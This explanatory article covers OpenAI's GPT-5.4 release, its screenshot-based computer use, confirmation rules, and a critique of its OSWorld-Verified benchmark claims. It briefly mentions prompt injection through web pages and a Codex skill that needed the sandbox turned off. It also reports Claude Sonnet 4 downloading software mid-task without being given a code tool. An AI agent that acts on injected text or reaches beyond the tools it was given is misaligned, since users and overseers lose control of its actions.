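# GPT-5.4: OpenAI's March 2026 model with built-in computer use and a one-million-token context window

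## What did OpenAI release on March 5, 2026?

GPT-5.4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on March 5, 2026 in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex, and its API, which lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software. A more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out the same day. OpenAI had previously offered separate models for hard questions and programming. GPT-5.4 handled both, and it could also operate a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. GPT-5.5 had reached ChatGPT by May and GPT-6 by October, going by the dates in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

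### Some terms

Language models process text in tokens, usually a few characters long, and API customers pay by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including both input and output. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-5.4* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 128,000 can be output. GPT-5.4 accepts text and images but produces only text. Its knowledge ends on August 31, 2025, about six months before its release, so it relies on web search or material from the user for anything later.

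An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files, and reading each result before taking the next step. In Codex, a model works as an agent on a software project, reading the code, changing it, running it and looking at the errors. When OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), programmers could already use Codex as an app, from the command line, inside a code editor or on the web.

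GPT-5.4 is also a reasoning model, meaning that it can produce a chain of thought, or working text, before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards, also describes how the company trains models to do this. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. According to OpenAI, the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

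Developers can adjust how much GPT-5.4 thinks by setting its "reasoning effort" to none, low, medium, high or xhigh (extra high). The default is none, but OpenAI ran its launch tests at xhigh except where it noted otherwise, so performance at the default setting can be well below the launch figures. On the telecom part of τ2-bench, which tests whether a model can solve a simulated customer's problem by using tools, GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% at xhigh and 64.3% at none. ChatGPT had its own version of this control, a thinking-time setting with levels from Light to Heavy.

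### Why there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking

GPT-5.4's immediate predecessor was GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), dated December 11, 2025, lists three versions for ChatGPT users: Instant for quick everyday answers, Thinking for harder work such as coding or long documents, and Pro for difficult questions that justify a longer wait. OpenAI also kept a separate line of coding models for Codex, such as GPT-5.2-Codex.

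GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, had already blurred that separation. OpenAI said it combined GPT-5.2-Codex's coding ability with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge, and ran 25% faster. The company promoted it for slide decks and data analysis as well as code. But people could use it only in Codex with a paid ChatGPT plan, not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and at first developers could not call it through the API.

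On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. Two days earlier, it had replaced its quick everyday model with GPT-5.3 Instant. The announcement of that model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), was mostly about tone, web answers and needless refusals, but OpenAI also said there that updates to Thinking and Pro would "follow soon".

OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking, and it gave two reasons for moving straight to 5.4. GPT-5.4 was its first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company wanted the version number to reflect that jump. It also wanted to simplify the choice of model inside Codex. OpenAI added that customers should expect the Instant and Thinking models to "evolve at different speeds". Their version numbers no longer matched in ChatGPT's menu, where a subscriber in mid-March 2026 had Instant at 5.3 and Thinking at 5.4.

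OpenAI's launch figures compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 because there was no general reasoning model called GPT-5.3. The system card gives this reason for using GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline. The numbering caused some confusion, and The Next Web (2026) warned that OpenAI had compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 instead of "the more recent GPT-5.3".

The warning is still partly justified. OpenAI's launch tables include GPT-5.3-Codex on many tests, and GPT-5.4's gains over that model tend to be smaller than the gains over GPT-5.2 that OpenAI cites in its text. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, GPT-5.4 scored 82.7%, 17 points above GPT-5.2 but only about 5 above GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3 Instant does not appear in the tables.

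### Two models, not three

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released two models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-pro, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. "GPT-5.4 Thinking" is ChatGPT's name for gpt-5.4. OpenAI had followed the same convention with GPT-5.2, whose Thinking version developers knew as gpt-5.2. Some reports overstated the number of models, including The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 Thinking After GPT-5.3 Instant Update*, which listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro as if they were three models.

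The table matches the names OpenAI's products used in March 2026, based on the launch posts and the company's customer guide, *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026).

| Name in ChatGPT | Name in the API | Release | ChatGPT plans with access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | March 3, 2026 | All |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | gpt-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | Plus, Team and Pro; Enterprise and Edu if an administrator switched on early access |
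| GPT-5.4 Pro | gpt-5.4-pro | March 5, 2026 | Pro and Enterprise |

"Pro" is the name of both a model and a subscription. Plus subscribers got GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro, while Pro subscribers got both.

OpenAI told developers that GPT-5.4 Pro "uses more compute to think harder" than GPT-5.4, that some requests could take several minutes, and that its lowest reasoning effort setting was medium. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual informal test. The Pro version took 4 minutes and 45 seconds and cost him $1.55.

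GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computation and costs more than GPT-5.4, scored higher on some of OpenAI's reported tests and lower on another. It led by 38.0% to 27.1% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and by 89.3% to 82.7% on BrowseComp. On OpenAI's internal test of investment-banking spreadsheets, it scored 83.6%, below GPT-5.4's 87.3%.

### What ChatGPT users saw

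The most visible change was that GPT-5.4 Thinking began its answers to long or complex requests with a preamble, a short outline of how it would approach the work. The user could then add instructions or change the direction while the model was still working. For example, someone who asked for a comparison of suppliers might notice from the outline that it covered only American firms and ask for European ones too, without waiting for the finished answer. GPT-5.3-Codex had already offered Codex users running updates and accepted instructions in the middle of a task. In ChatGPT, the feature started on the website and in the Android app, and OpenAI said the iOS app would get it soon.

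OpenAI also said GPT-5.4 was better at web research, especially for specific questions whose answers are on one or two obscure pages. It said the model kept searching for more rounds and combined its findings better. As evidence, OpenAI reported a BrowseComp score 17 points higher than GPT-5.2's. It noted that it had tested GPT-5.4 later, after its search system and the internet had changed, and had blocked more websites containing the test's answers. The longer blocklist would, if anything, have lowered GPT-5.4's score, but the newer search system could have raised it, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the model.

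OpenAI offered the million-token context window only through the API and as an experimental feature that users could turn on in Codex. ChatGPT kept the same context windows it had for GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to OpenAI, users who manually selected Thinking had had 256,000 tokens since February 20, half for input and half for output.

OpenAI began gradually rolling out GPT-5.4 Thinking to Plus, Team and Pro subscribers on March 5. (OpenAI's customer guide lists Team as Business.) In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, which are for large organizations and universities, an administrator had to turn on early access. Otherwise, employees and students had to wait until the early-access period ended, which OpenAI put at about seven days after a launch.

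People on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, did not get GPT-5.4. On March 18 they got a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, through a "Thinking" option in the message menu. Paying users who had GPT-5.4 fell back to GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their usage limits.

GPT-5.3 Instant remained the default for most everyday conversations after GPT-5.4's release, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking*. Subscribers could still use GPT-5.2 Thinking under "Legacy Models" until its scheduled retirement on June 5, 2026. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11 and automatically moved existing GPT-5.1 Thinking conversations to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

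### What OpenAI claimed for it

The launch was a pitch to businesses above all. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, described it as a challenge to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose stronghold was corporate customers. OpenAI made five main claims:

- GPT-5.4 was the company's first general-purpose model with built-in computer use, and it completed 75.0% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of work on a real desktop system, where OpenAI put human performance at 72.4%.
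- It accepted up to about one million tokens of context, enough, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, to analyze an entire codebase or a long document collection in a single request.
- On GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work products with those of professionals in 44 occupations, it matched or beat the professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2.
- It equalled or surpassed GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, with 57.7% against 56.8%.
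- On a set of prompts where users had flagged factual errors, its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI published very little about how it built the model. The system card has two paragraphs on data and training. In them, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.4 Thinking, like its other models, was trained on data from the public internet, from third parties that give OpenAI access to their material, and from users, human trainers and researchers. The company filtered the data for quality, to reduce personal information, and to keep out harmful content. The rest of the two paragraphs is the general description of reinforcement learning given above.

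Neither the launch post nor the system card's account of training gives GPT-5.4's architecture, its number of parameters (the adjustable values usually counted to measure a model's size), or the amount of data and computation used to train it. OpenAI also didn't name the training hardware in the launch post, though it had named the NVIDIA chips behind its training infrastructure when it launched GPT-5.2 and the exact NVIDIA system on which it trained GPT-5.3-Codex.

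How GPT-5.4 relates to its predecessors is also unclear. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.4 "incorporates" the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, which could mean that OpenAI continued training the same underlying model, trained a new one on similar coding tasks, or did something else. Similarly, the phrase "more compute" doesn't specify what GPT-5.4 Pro does differently internally.

OpenAI shared training details only about particular behaviors. It trained GPT-5.4 to support compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that work can continue. It also trained the model to follow rules about when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer, and to undo its own changes to files without disturbing the user's. Outsiders can't tell from these details whether the higher scores came from a bigger model, better data or longer reinforcement learning.

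## How does GPT-5.4 operate a computer?

GPT-5.4 receives pictures of a screen and returns instructions, which the developer's program carries out. The program might do this in a browser window, on a whole desktop or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one.

### The screenshot loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps:

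1. The program sends the model a task in plain language and switches on the API's "computer" tool.
2. The model returns a "computer call", which contains a list of actions.
3. The program carries out the actions in order.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.
5. The exchange repeats until the model's response no longer contains a computer call.

The model can click, double-click, move the pointer, drag, scroll, type, press keys, wait or request a screenshot. To click, it specifies a mouse button and the pixel coordinates of a point on the screenshot. In a sample call from OpenAI, the model left-clicks a search field at x = 405, y = 157 and then types "penguin".

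The developer's program has to translate these actions for its own system. In OpenAI's sample code for a Linux desktop, a click becomes a command that moves the pointer to the coordinates and presses the button, and "wait" becomes a two-second pause.

### Adding a calendar event

OpenAI's launch post included a video of GPT-5.4 sending emails and scheduling a calendar event in this way. The following example is invented but uses the documented calls. Suppose a calendar website is open in a 1600-by-900-pixel browser window, and the user wants to schedule a "Budget review" for Thursday, March 12, 2026, from 3 to 4 p.m.

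The program's first request contains only the task and the computer tool. The model has no picture of the screen yet, so it returns a request for a screenshot. OpenAI tells developers that this is normal.

The program's second request contains the screenshot, which shows a week of appointments and a "Create" button near the top left. The model returns one click, at x = 96, y = 140. The form hasn't appeared yet, so the model has no coordinates for its fields and can't fill them in.

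The third request contains a screenshot of the empty form. The model can now return several actions at once. It clicks the title field, types "Budget review", clicks the date field, presses Ctrl+A to select the old date, and types the new one. Then it clicks the start time, presses Ctrl+A, types "3:00 PM", and presses Tab. The program carries out all nine actions before taking another screenshot.

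In the fourth request, the model receives a picture of the completed form. The calendar has automatically set the end time to 4 p.m. If the date were wrong, the model could correct it now. All the details are correct, so it returns a click on "Save".

The fifth request shows the event in Thursday's column. The model replies in ordinary text that the event is on the calendar. The program stops because the reply contains no computer call.

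The twelve actions therefore take five requests. They would have taken thirteen with OpenAI's older model for this work, computer-use-preview, which returned only one action per call. But when actions are grouped, the model gets no new screenshot until the whole group is finished. If clicking the date field opened a pop-up over the start time, the next click would land on the pop-up, and the model could detect this only from the next screenshot. OpenAI now advises developers to send a new screenshot after each short group of actions.

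The model's final message doesn't prove that the event was saved, either. OpenAI recommends checking the actual result. Here, the program could look up the event in the calendar. OpenAI also recommends limits on steps, time or cost, in case the model never finishes.

### Writing code instead of clicking

GPT-5.4 can also write a short script for the developer's program to run. For a browser, the script might use Playwright, a library for opening pages, filling in fields and pressing buttons from code. For a whole desktop, it might use PyAutoGUI, a similar library that controls the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI says it explicitly trained GPT-5.4 to write such scripts and to combine them with screenshots.

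In the calendar example, one script could find the title field by its label, fill in the form and press "Save". Playwright can find page elements through the DOM (document object model), the browser's structured record of the page, so the script wouldn't need screen coordinates. A script helps more when the task is repetitive. To copy forty meetings from a spreadsheet with the screenshot loop, the model would have to fill in the form forty times. A single script could repeat the steps for every meeting and skip any already on the calendar.

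OpenAI recommends code for work that involves loops, conditions or inspecting a page's structure, and says code can be faster and use fewer tokens on longer jobs. It recommends the screenshot loop for tasks a person could do through the interface, such as navigating a site or filling in a form. Screenshots are also necessary when a program can't access the structure behind the picture, as often happens with a remote desktop. A code environment should therefore usually let the model request screenshots too.

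Developers with their own browser-control tools could keep them and let GPT-5.4 call them like any other tool. OpenAI suggested comparing this setup with the built-in tool on number of turns, time taken, recovery from unexpected screens, and how well the model followed rules about confirmation and sensitive data.

In all these setups, OpenAI advises developers to isolate the browser or desktop from the rest of the machine. For a browser on the developer's own computer, it recommends disabling extensions and access to local files where possible. It also says the browser should not inherit the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

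### Testing an app while building it

OpenAI released an experimental Codex skill called Playwright (Interactive) alongside GPT-5.4. A skill is a set of written instructions that Codex can load for a particular kind of job. This one lets Codex open a web or desktop app it is building, use it, look at the result and fix any problems. The browser session stays open between changes, so Codex doesn't have to start again each time.

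Under the instructions in *playwright-interactive*, Codex begins with a checklist based on the user's requirements, the features it has built and the claims it expects to make in its final answer. It must add at least two scenarios outside normal use. It then tests the app with real clicks and key presses. Codex may also use a script to inspect the app's internal state, but this doesn't count as a test of the controls. It separately checks the app's appearance for problems such as clipped text and weak contrast. For interactive products, Codex also spends 30 to 90 seconds trying things beyond the planned tests.

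OpenAI showed a theme park game that GPT-5.4 had made with this skill and an image generator. During testing, the model built and expanded the park over several rounds, placed and removed paths, and checked that the guests and queues behaved correctly. OpenAI called the prompt "lightly specified", although it was two paragraphs long and asked for several rounds of play-testing.

OpenAI's *playwright-interactive* (2026) required users to run Codex with its sandbox disabled. The sandbox limits what Codex can reach on the user's computer, so anyone who tried the skill gave up that protection. OpenAI described the requirement as temporary, until the skill worked inside the sandbox.

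### Why image resolution matters

A model that clicks on coordinates needs a screenshot sharp enough to locate its target. If the API shrinks the screenshot before the model receives it, small buttons lose detail, and a small error in the click position on the shrunken image becomes a larger error on the full-size screen.

OpenAI introduced an image setting called "original" with GPT-5.4. It preserves images up to 10.24 million pixels or 6,000 pixels on the longer side, whichever limit is lower. At the existing "high" setting, the limits are 2.56 million pixels and 2,048 pixels on the longer side. OpenAI said early API users saw strong gains in click accuracy with either setting.

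The API divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels each. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision*, "original" allows 10,000 patches and "high" allows 2,500, which gives the totals of 10.24 million and 2.56 million pixels.

For example, a 4K screen measures 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. At "original", the screenshot needs 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches, so it fits without shrinking. At "high", the API reduces it to 2,048 by 1,152. A 24-pixel-wide icon then shrinks to about 13 pixels, and a one-pixel error in the reduced screenshot moves the click by almost two pixels on the real screen.

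Screenshot resolution may substantially affect how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on the desktop test OSWorld-Verified, but later reported 74.0% with screenshots kept at their original resolution.

The disadvantage is cost, because image patches count as input tokens. At the rate of 1.2 tokens per patch that OpenAI listed in October 2026, the full 4K screenshot uses 9,792 tokens, compared with 2,765 at "high". To reduce the cost, developers can shrink the screenshot themselves. OpenAI reports strong performance at 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900. A 1600 by 900 screenshot uses about 1,740 tokens, but the program then has to convert the model's coordinates back to the real screen, or it will click in the wrong place. For the 4K screen, it would multiply them by 2.4, so a click at x = 500, y = 300 would become one at x = 1,200, y = 720.

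OpenAI advises against using the "high" or "low" image setting for computer use. GPT-5.4 defaulted to "high", so developers had to request "original" explicitly.

The model also had a fault in its image encoder, the component that turns a picture into a form the model can process. OpenAI fixed it on March 13, eight days after the release. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) calls it "a small bug" and says only that the fix might improve some uses involving images. OpenAI didn't say what caused the fault or whether it affected clicking or the launch scores. Tests that outside developers ran through the API before the fix may therefore have slightly underrated GPT-5.4's vision.

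### What "native" means

OpenAI called GPT-5.4 its first general-purpose model with "native" computer use, meaning that the ability is part of the general model. Developers still have to supply the computer and the program that carries out the actions.

Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI had a separate model for operating computers. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced it in January 2025 as the model behind Operator, an agent that performed tasks on the web. The model combined the vision of GPT-4o, an earlier general model, with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. On March 11, 2025, OpenAI released a version to developers as computer-use-preview. Microsoft's *computer-use-preview* (2025) lists it as a separate model.

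With GPT-5.4, one model could write a web form, open it in a browser, find that a button didn't work and fix the code. A developer using computer-use-preview would probably have wanted a different model for the programming. Existing users of the preview had fairly little to change: they had to switch to the new model and tool names and make their programs accept a list of actions instead of a single one.

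The word "general-purpose" matters in OpenAI's claim because the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex scored only one point below GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified when it received full-resolution screenshots. Most of the ability had therefore reached OpenAI's coding line a month earlier, and GPT-5.4 brought it to the general-purpose models.

OpenAI's claim also applied only to its own models. Anthropic had offered computer use in a general model since October 2024, when it released a test version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* uses the same basic method, giving Claude screenshots and control of the mouse and keyboard.

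### When the model has to ask first

An agent that can click "Save" can also click "Buy" or "Delete", so OpenAI trains its models to ask the user before certain actions. OpenAI trained a single set of rules for this into earlier models, but it trained GPT-5.4 to follow written rules that the model receives at the time of use. OpenAI supplies a platform policy for high-risk actions, and developers can add a policy for their own product.

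The change lets OpenAI correct a bad rule quickly, without retraining the model. Developers can also match the rules to the job. A company testing its own website with fake accounts might allow the agent to submit any form, while a bank might require confirmation for each one. OpenAI said the same method could let ordinary users set their own rules, but it didn't offer this at launch.

OpenAI also gives developers detailed advice on when an agent should ask:

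| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand control to the user | The last step of changing a password; bypassing a browser's security warning |
| Ask immediately before acting | Making a payment; deleting data; sending a message; installing downloaded software |
| Go ahead if the user's original request allowed it | Logging in to a site the user asked for; uploading or moving files |

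The agent should do as much safe work as it can before it interrupts the user. In the calendar example, it could save a private event without asking. If the user had also wanted to invite a colleague, saving would send an invitation in the user's name, so the agent should fill in the form and ask just before clicking "Save". Typing sensitive information into a form already counts as sharing it, so the agent has to ask before it types, unless the user has specifically approved that use of the information.

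Only the user can give permission. An instruction on a web page or in an email doesn't count, even if it looks urgent, because it could be a prompt injection, which is an attempt by someone else to take over the agent.

For the launch, OpenAI ran a new version of its test of these confirmations on three models. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.00.

| Model | Payments and other financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
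|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.2, which suggests that OpenAI made the rules adjustable without making the model less careful. The scores are hard to interpret further because OpenAI didn't say how many cases it used, or whether the failures behind the 0.94 were risky actions taken without asking or needless questions about harmless actions. It also didn't give a separate result for rules written by developers, which were the new part.

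Even with a perfect score, the model can still fail to follow the confirmation policy. The developer's program carries out the model's actions, so it can be stricter and refuse any of them. OpenAI advises developers to list the sites and actions an agent may use and to block everything else.

### What later models changed

OpenAI extended the computer tool to GPT-5.4 mini on March 17, 2026, but not to the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. When GPT-5.5 reached the API on April 24, OpenAI made "original" the default image setting, so developers no longer had to remember to select it.

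GPT-5.6, which came out in July, accepted much larger images. According to OpenAI, the API shrinks an image for that model only if one side is longer than 65,535 pixels, and it rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches, or roughly 30 million pixels. On September 25, OpenAI fixed another image bug, in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This time it said computer use was among the tasks affected and advised developers to rerun their tests.

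For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI now recommends using code to operate a computer and keeps the screenshot-based computer tool as an alternative. Since September 29, developers have been able to use a browser that OpenAI hosts instead of setting up their own, and OpenAI's software library can now run the loop for them.

In one of the library's examples, the model fills in a visitor's badge for someone called Mira. The developer's code lets the model type that name in the name field and click the button that creates the badge, and blocks every other action.

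## Did GPT-5.4 outperform people at using a computer?

GPT-5.4 narrowly outperformed people on one benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI reported that it completed 75.0% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people and 47.3% for GPT-5.2. The people were students who attempted an earlier version of the tasks, using software that was new to them. GPT-5.4 could probably do short desktop jobs about as reliably as a capable beginner, but the scores don't show that it was better than someone who uses the same programs every day.

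### How OSWorld works

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *OSWorld* (2024) to test whether models could do ordinary work with real programs. Eight tasks need Google Drive and can fail to start properly, so the OSWorld website allows testers to leave them out and run the other 361.

The tasks involve the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the GIMP image editor, the VS Code code editor, and LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Some also need basic parts of the system, such as the file manager or the terminal, where users type commands. In 268 tasks the model works in a single application, and in the other 101 it uses several. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because a program has dropped the feature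 the user wants. The model passes these only if it reports that the task is impossible.

Many of the requests come from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and they can be as vague as real ones. In one, a user has closed the slide panel in a presentation program and writes "idk how to get it back".

Each task starts in the middle of someone's work. A setup script restores the virtual machine to a saved state, loads the necessary files and opens the right windows. The model then uses the mouse and keyboard until it signals that the task is finished, gives up or reaches the step limit. A checking script then inspects the state of the machine. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions because a finished spreadsheet, a changed browser setting and an edited photo all need different checks.

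In one task, the user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The model has to work out that this means cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store in a browser, then find Chrome's controls for them and delete Amazon's. The checking script retrieves Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine and only checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. A model that deleted every cookie, logging the user out of other websites, would probably pass too.

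The models of 2024 were very bad at using a computer. The best result in the original study was 12.24%, from GPT-4 working with a text description of the screen.

### The 2025 repairs

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released OSWorld-Verified on July 28, 2025. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people had spent roughly two months working through more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors. Some instructions had several reasonable readings, and some checking scripts rejected correct work. For example, one task is to set double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. XLANG Lab decided to accept the answer whether or not the model also changed the blank line between them.

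XLANG Lab said it had mostly changed the checking scripts and had rewritten instructions only when necessary. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later found that the July update had affected most of the instructions, and that XLANG Lab had since changed about another 10% of them. OSWorld-Verified scores from different months can therefore come from slightly different tests.

### Where the human figure comes from

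OpenAI's footnote cites the original OSWorld paper for the 72.4%. Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks. The median time was 112 seconds, although a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. The students completed only about 50% of the tasks that took over three minutes.

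In their account of the test, Xie and colleagues don't say how many students took it, so readers can't tell how much the result depended on who took part, or how an average student compared with the best one.

The students also took a different version of the test from the one GPT-5.4 took. XLANG Lab kept the figure of about 72% from its original study when it released OSWorld-Verified, so OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's score on the repaired tasks with the students' score on the unrepaired ones. The repairs would probably have raised the students' score too, by an unknown amount, since a person can't pass a task whose website has disappeared or whose script rejects the right answer. Epoch AI assumed that the students' failures came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks, only some of which XLANG Lab has fixed.

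GPT-5.4's lead was 2.6 percentage points, or about ten tasks. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks, or around 36, had errors serious enough to make them invalid. Scores also vary between runs of the same system, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.2 points in the official results, as copied in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.4, without a margin of error or the number of runs.

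A better comparison would test the model and a stated number of people, some of them experienced with the software, on the same version of the tasks. Experienced users would probably beat the students, because much of a beginner's difficulty is finding the right menu in a program like GIMP.

### What the tasks measure

One of Epoch AI's two reviewers inspected every task, and the other checked a random sample of the first one's judgments. They concluded that a near-perfect score would mean a model can do simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs. Most of the jobs are a small part of a larger activity. The median task takes at least six actions, such as clicks or text entries. One task of this length is to fill the background layer of an image with green without changing the object in front of it. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions. One of them, grading multiple-choice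 exams and entering the detailed scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

Many of the tasks also need less clicking than the term "computer use" implies. Epoch AI found that a model could complete about 15% of them using only the terminal. In another 30% or so, it could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python programs. For instance, a person would use the spreadsheet program to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, but a model can write a few lines of code that edit the file directly. The checking script accepts either method.

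OpenAI described OSWorld-Verified as a test of working through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. But a model with a keyboard can also open a terminal and write code. Epoch AI saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 download spreadsheet-editing software during a task, although the testers hadn't given it a separate tool for running code. GPT-5.4 was a strong programmer, so some of its 75.0% score may have come from code. This matters for software that the model can operate only by clicking, though not to a user who only wants a spreadsheet filled in. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for work done by clicking and work done with code.

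Interpreting the instructions can be harder than operating the program. In one task, the model has to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, center and left, respectively. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two slides the box belongs to a group of boxes. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning correctly.

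Some of the remaining checks are too strict or too lax. One user asks for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script accepts only noon on both days, a time the user never mentioned. Another user can't click on the right cell because the spreadsheet is too large on the screen, and asks the model to "zoom out a little bit". The script tests only whether the zoom level has dropped from its initial 260%, so a model that reduced it to an unreadable 10% would pass.

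About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites and can become easier, harder or impossible when those sites change. For all these reasons, Epoch AI warned that differences between OSWorld scores are hard to interpret. A difference as small as 2.6 points is especially hard to interpret.

### How much of the gain came with GPT-5.4?

The jump from GPT-5.2's 47.3% to GPT-5.4's 75.0% is much too large for faulty tasks or luck to explain. Seeing when it happened requires including GPT-5.3-Codex at its higher score, which a footnote in OpenAI's launch post reports for full-resolution screenshots.

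OpenAI published these figures before and after the revision:

| Model | Score reported in February 2026 | Score reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 75.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored 27.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 but only one point higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, a difference of about four tasks. On the revised figures, GPT-5.3-Codex also beat the students. However, its users couldn't have obtained that result in February, because OpenAI introduced the image setting with GPT-5.4.

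GPT-5.2's score also rose, by 9.4 points, close to GPT-5.3-Codex's 9.3-point rise. Sharper screenshots may have helped both models, but OpenAI's footnote covers only GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company didn't explain the change in GPT-5.2's score. GPT-5.4's 75.0% is 37 points higher than the 37.9% reported for GPT-5.2 in February, but about 9 of those points come from the change in GPT-5.2's reported score.

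In both months' figures, the large improvement in OpenAI's models came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored about 27 points higher than GPT-5.2.

### Was GPT-5.4 the first to pass the human figure?

No. OpenAI called GPT-5.4's result state of the art and said it surpassed human performance, but it didn't claim to be first. At least four other systems already had higher reported scores than the students:

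| Date | System | Score | In the official results in August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OSAgent, from AGI, Inc. | 76.3% | No |
| December 2025 | Agent S, from Simular | 72.6% | Yes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic | 72.7% | No |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent, from Lenovo | 74.5% | Yes |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4, from OpenAI | 75.0% | No |

The official results are those that the OSWorld team has verified. The others, including GPT-5.4's, are the developers' own.

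The earliest entry is also the most doubtful. *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (AGI, Inc., 2025) reported a score of 76.26% for OSAgent, also called AGI-0. That would put it more than a point ahead of GPT-5.4, four and a half months earlier. But AGI, Inc. wrote that it had trained the agent on "hundreds of thousands of synthetic and OSWorld tasks", rewarding it when task-specific scripts confirmed success. The company didn't say whether it had kept the test's own tasks out of the training. If it hadn't, the score is weak evidence of how OSAgent would do on new tasks.

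Simular (2025) announced in December that its Agent S was the first system to beat the human score. It scored 72.6%, less than one task ahead of the students. Agent S is a framework, software that organizes one or more models into a workflow. For this result, it made several attempts at each task and selected the best one. Yutori's copy of the official results lists ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. With Opus 4.5 and one attempt per task, it averaged 66.0%. A person would presumably also score above 72% if they could try each task ten times and keep the best attempt.

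Claude Opus 4.6 is more comparable to GPT-5.4 because it is a general model. It completed about one more task than the students. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a February 6 correction specifying that its OSWorld results are for OSWorld-Verified. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, a framework built around Claude Opus 4.5, reached 74.5% on February 25, eight days before GPT-5.4's release.

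OpenAI's claim to the best score is true only if OSAgent is excluded, and then GPT-5.4 leads HIPPO Agent by just half a point, or about two tasks. HIPPO Agent could also run code through a separate channel, so the two setups weren't identical.

### Tests in the browser

OpenAI also ran two tests of browser use. On WebArena-Verified, GPT-5.4, which could use both screenshots and the page's DOM, scored 67.3%, against 65.4% for GPT-5.2. The gain of 1.9 points is much smaller than the one on OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that GPT-5.2 could already read web pages through the DOM and had less need to click accurately.

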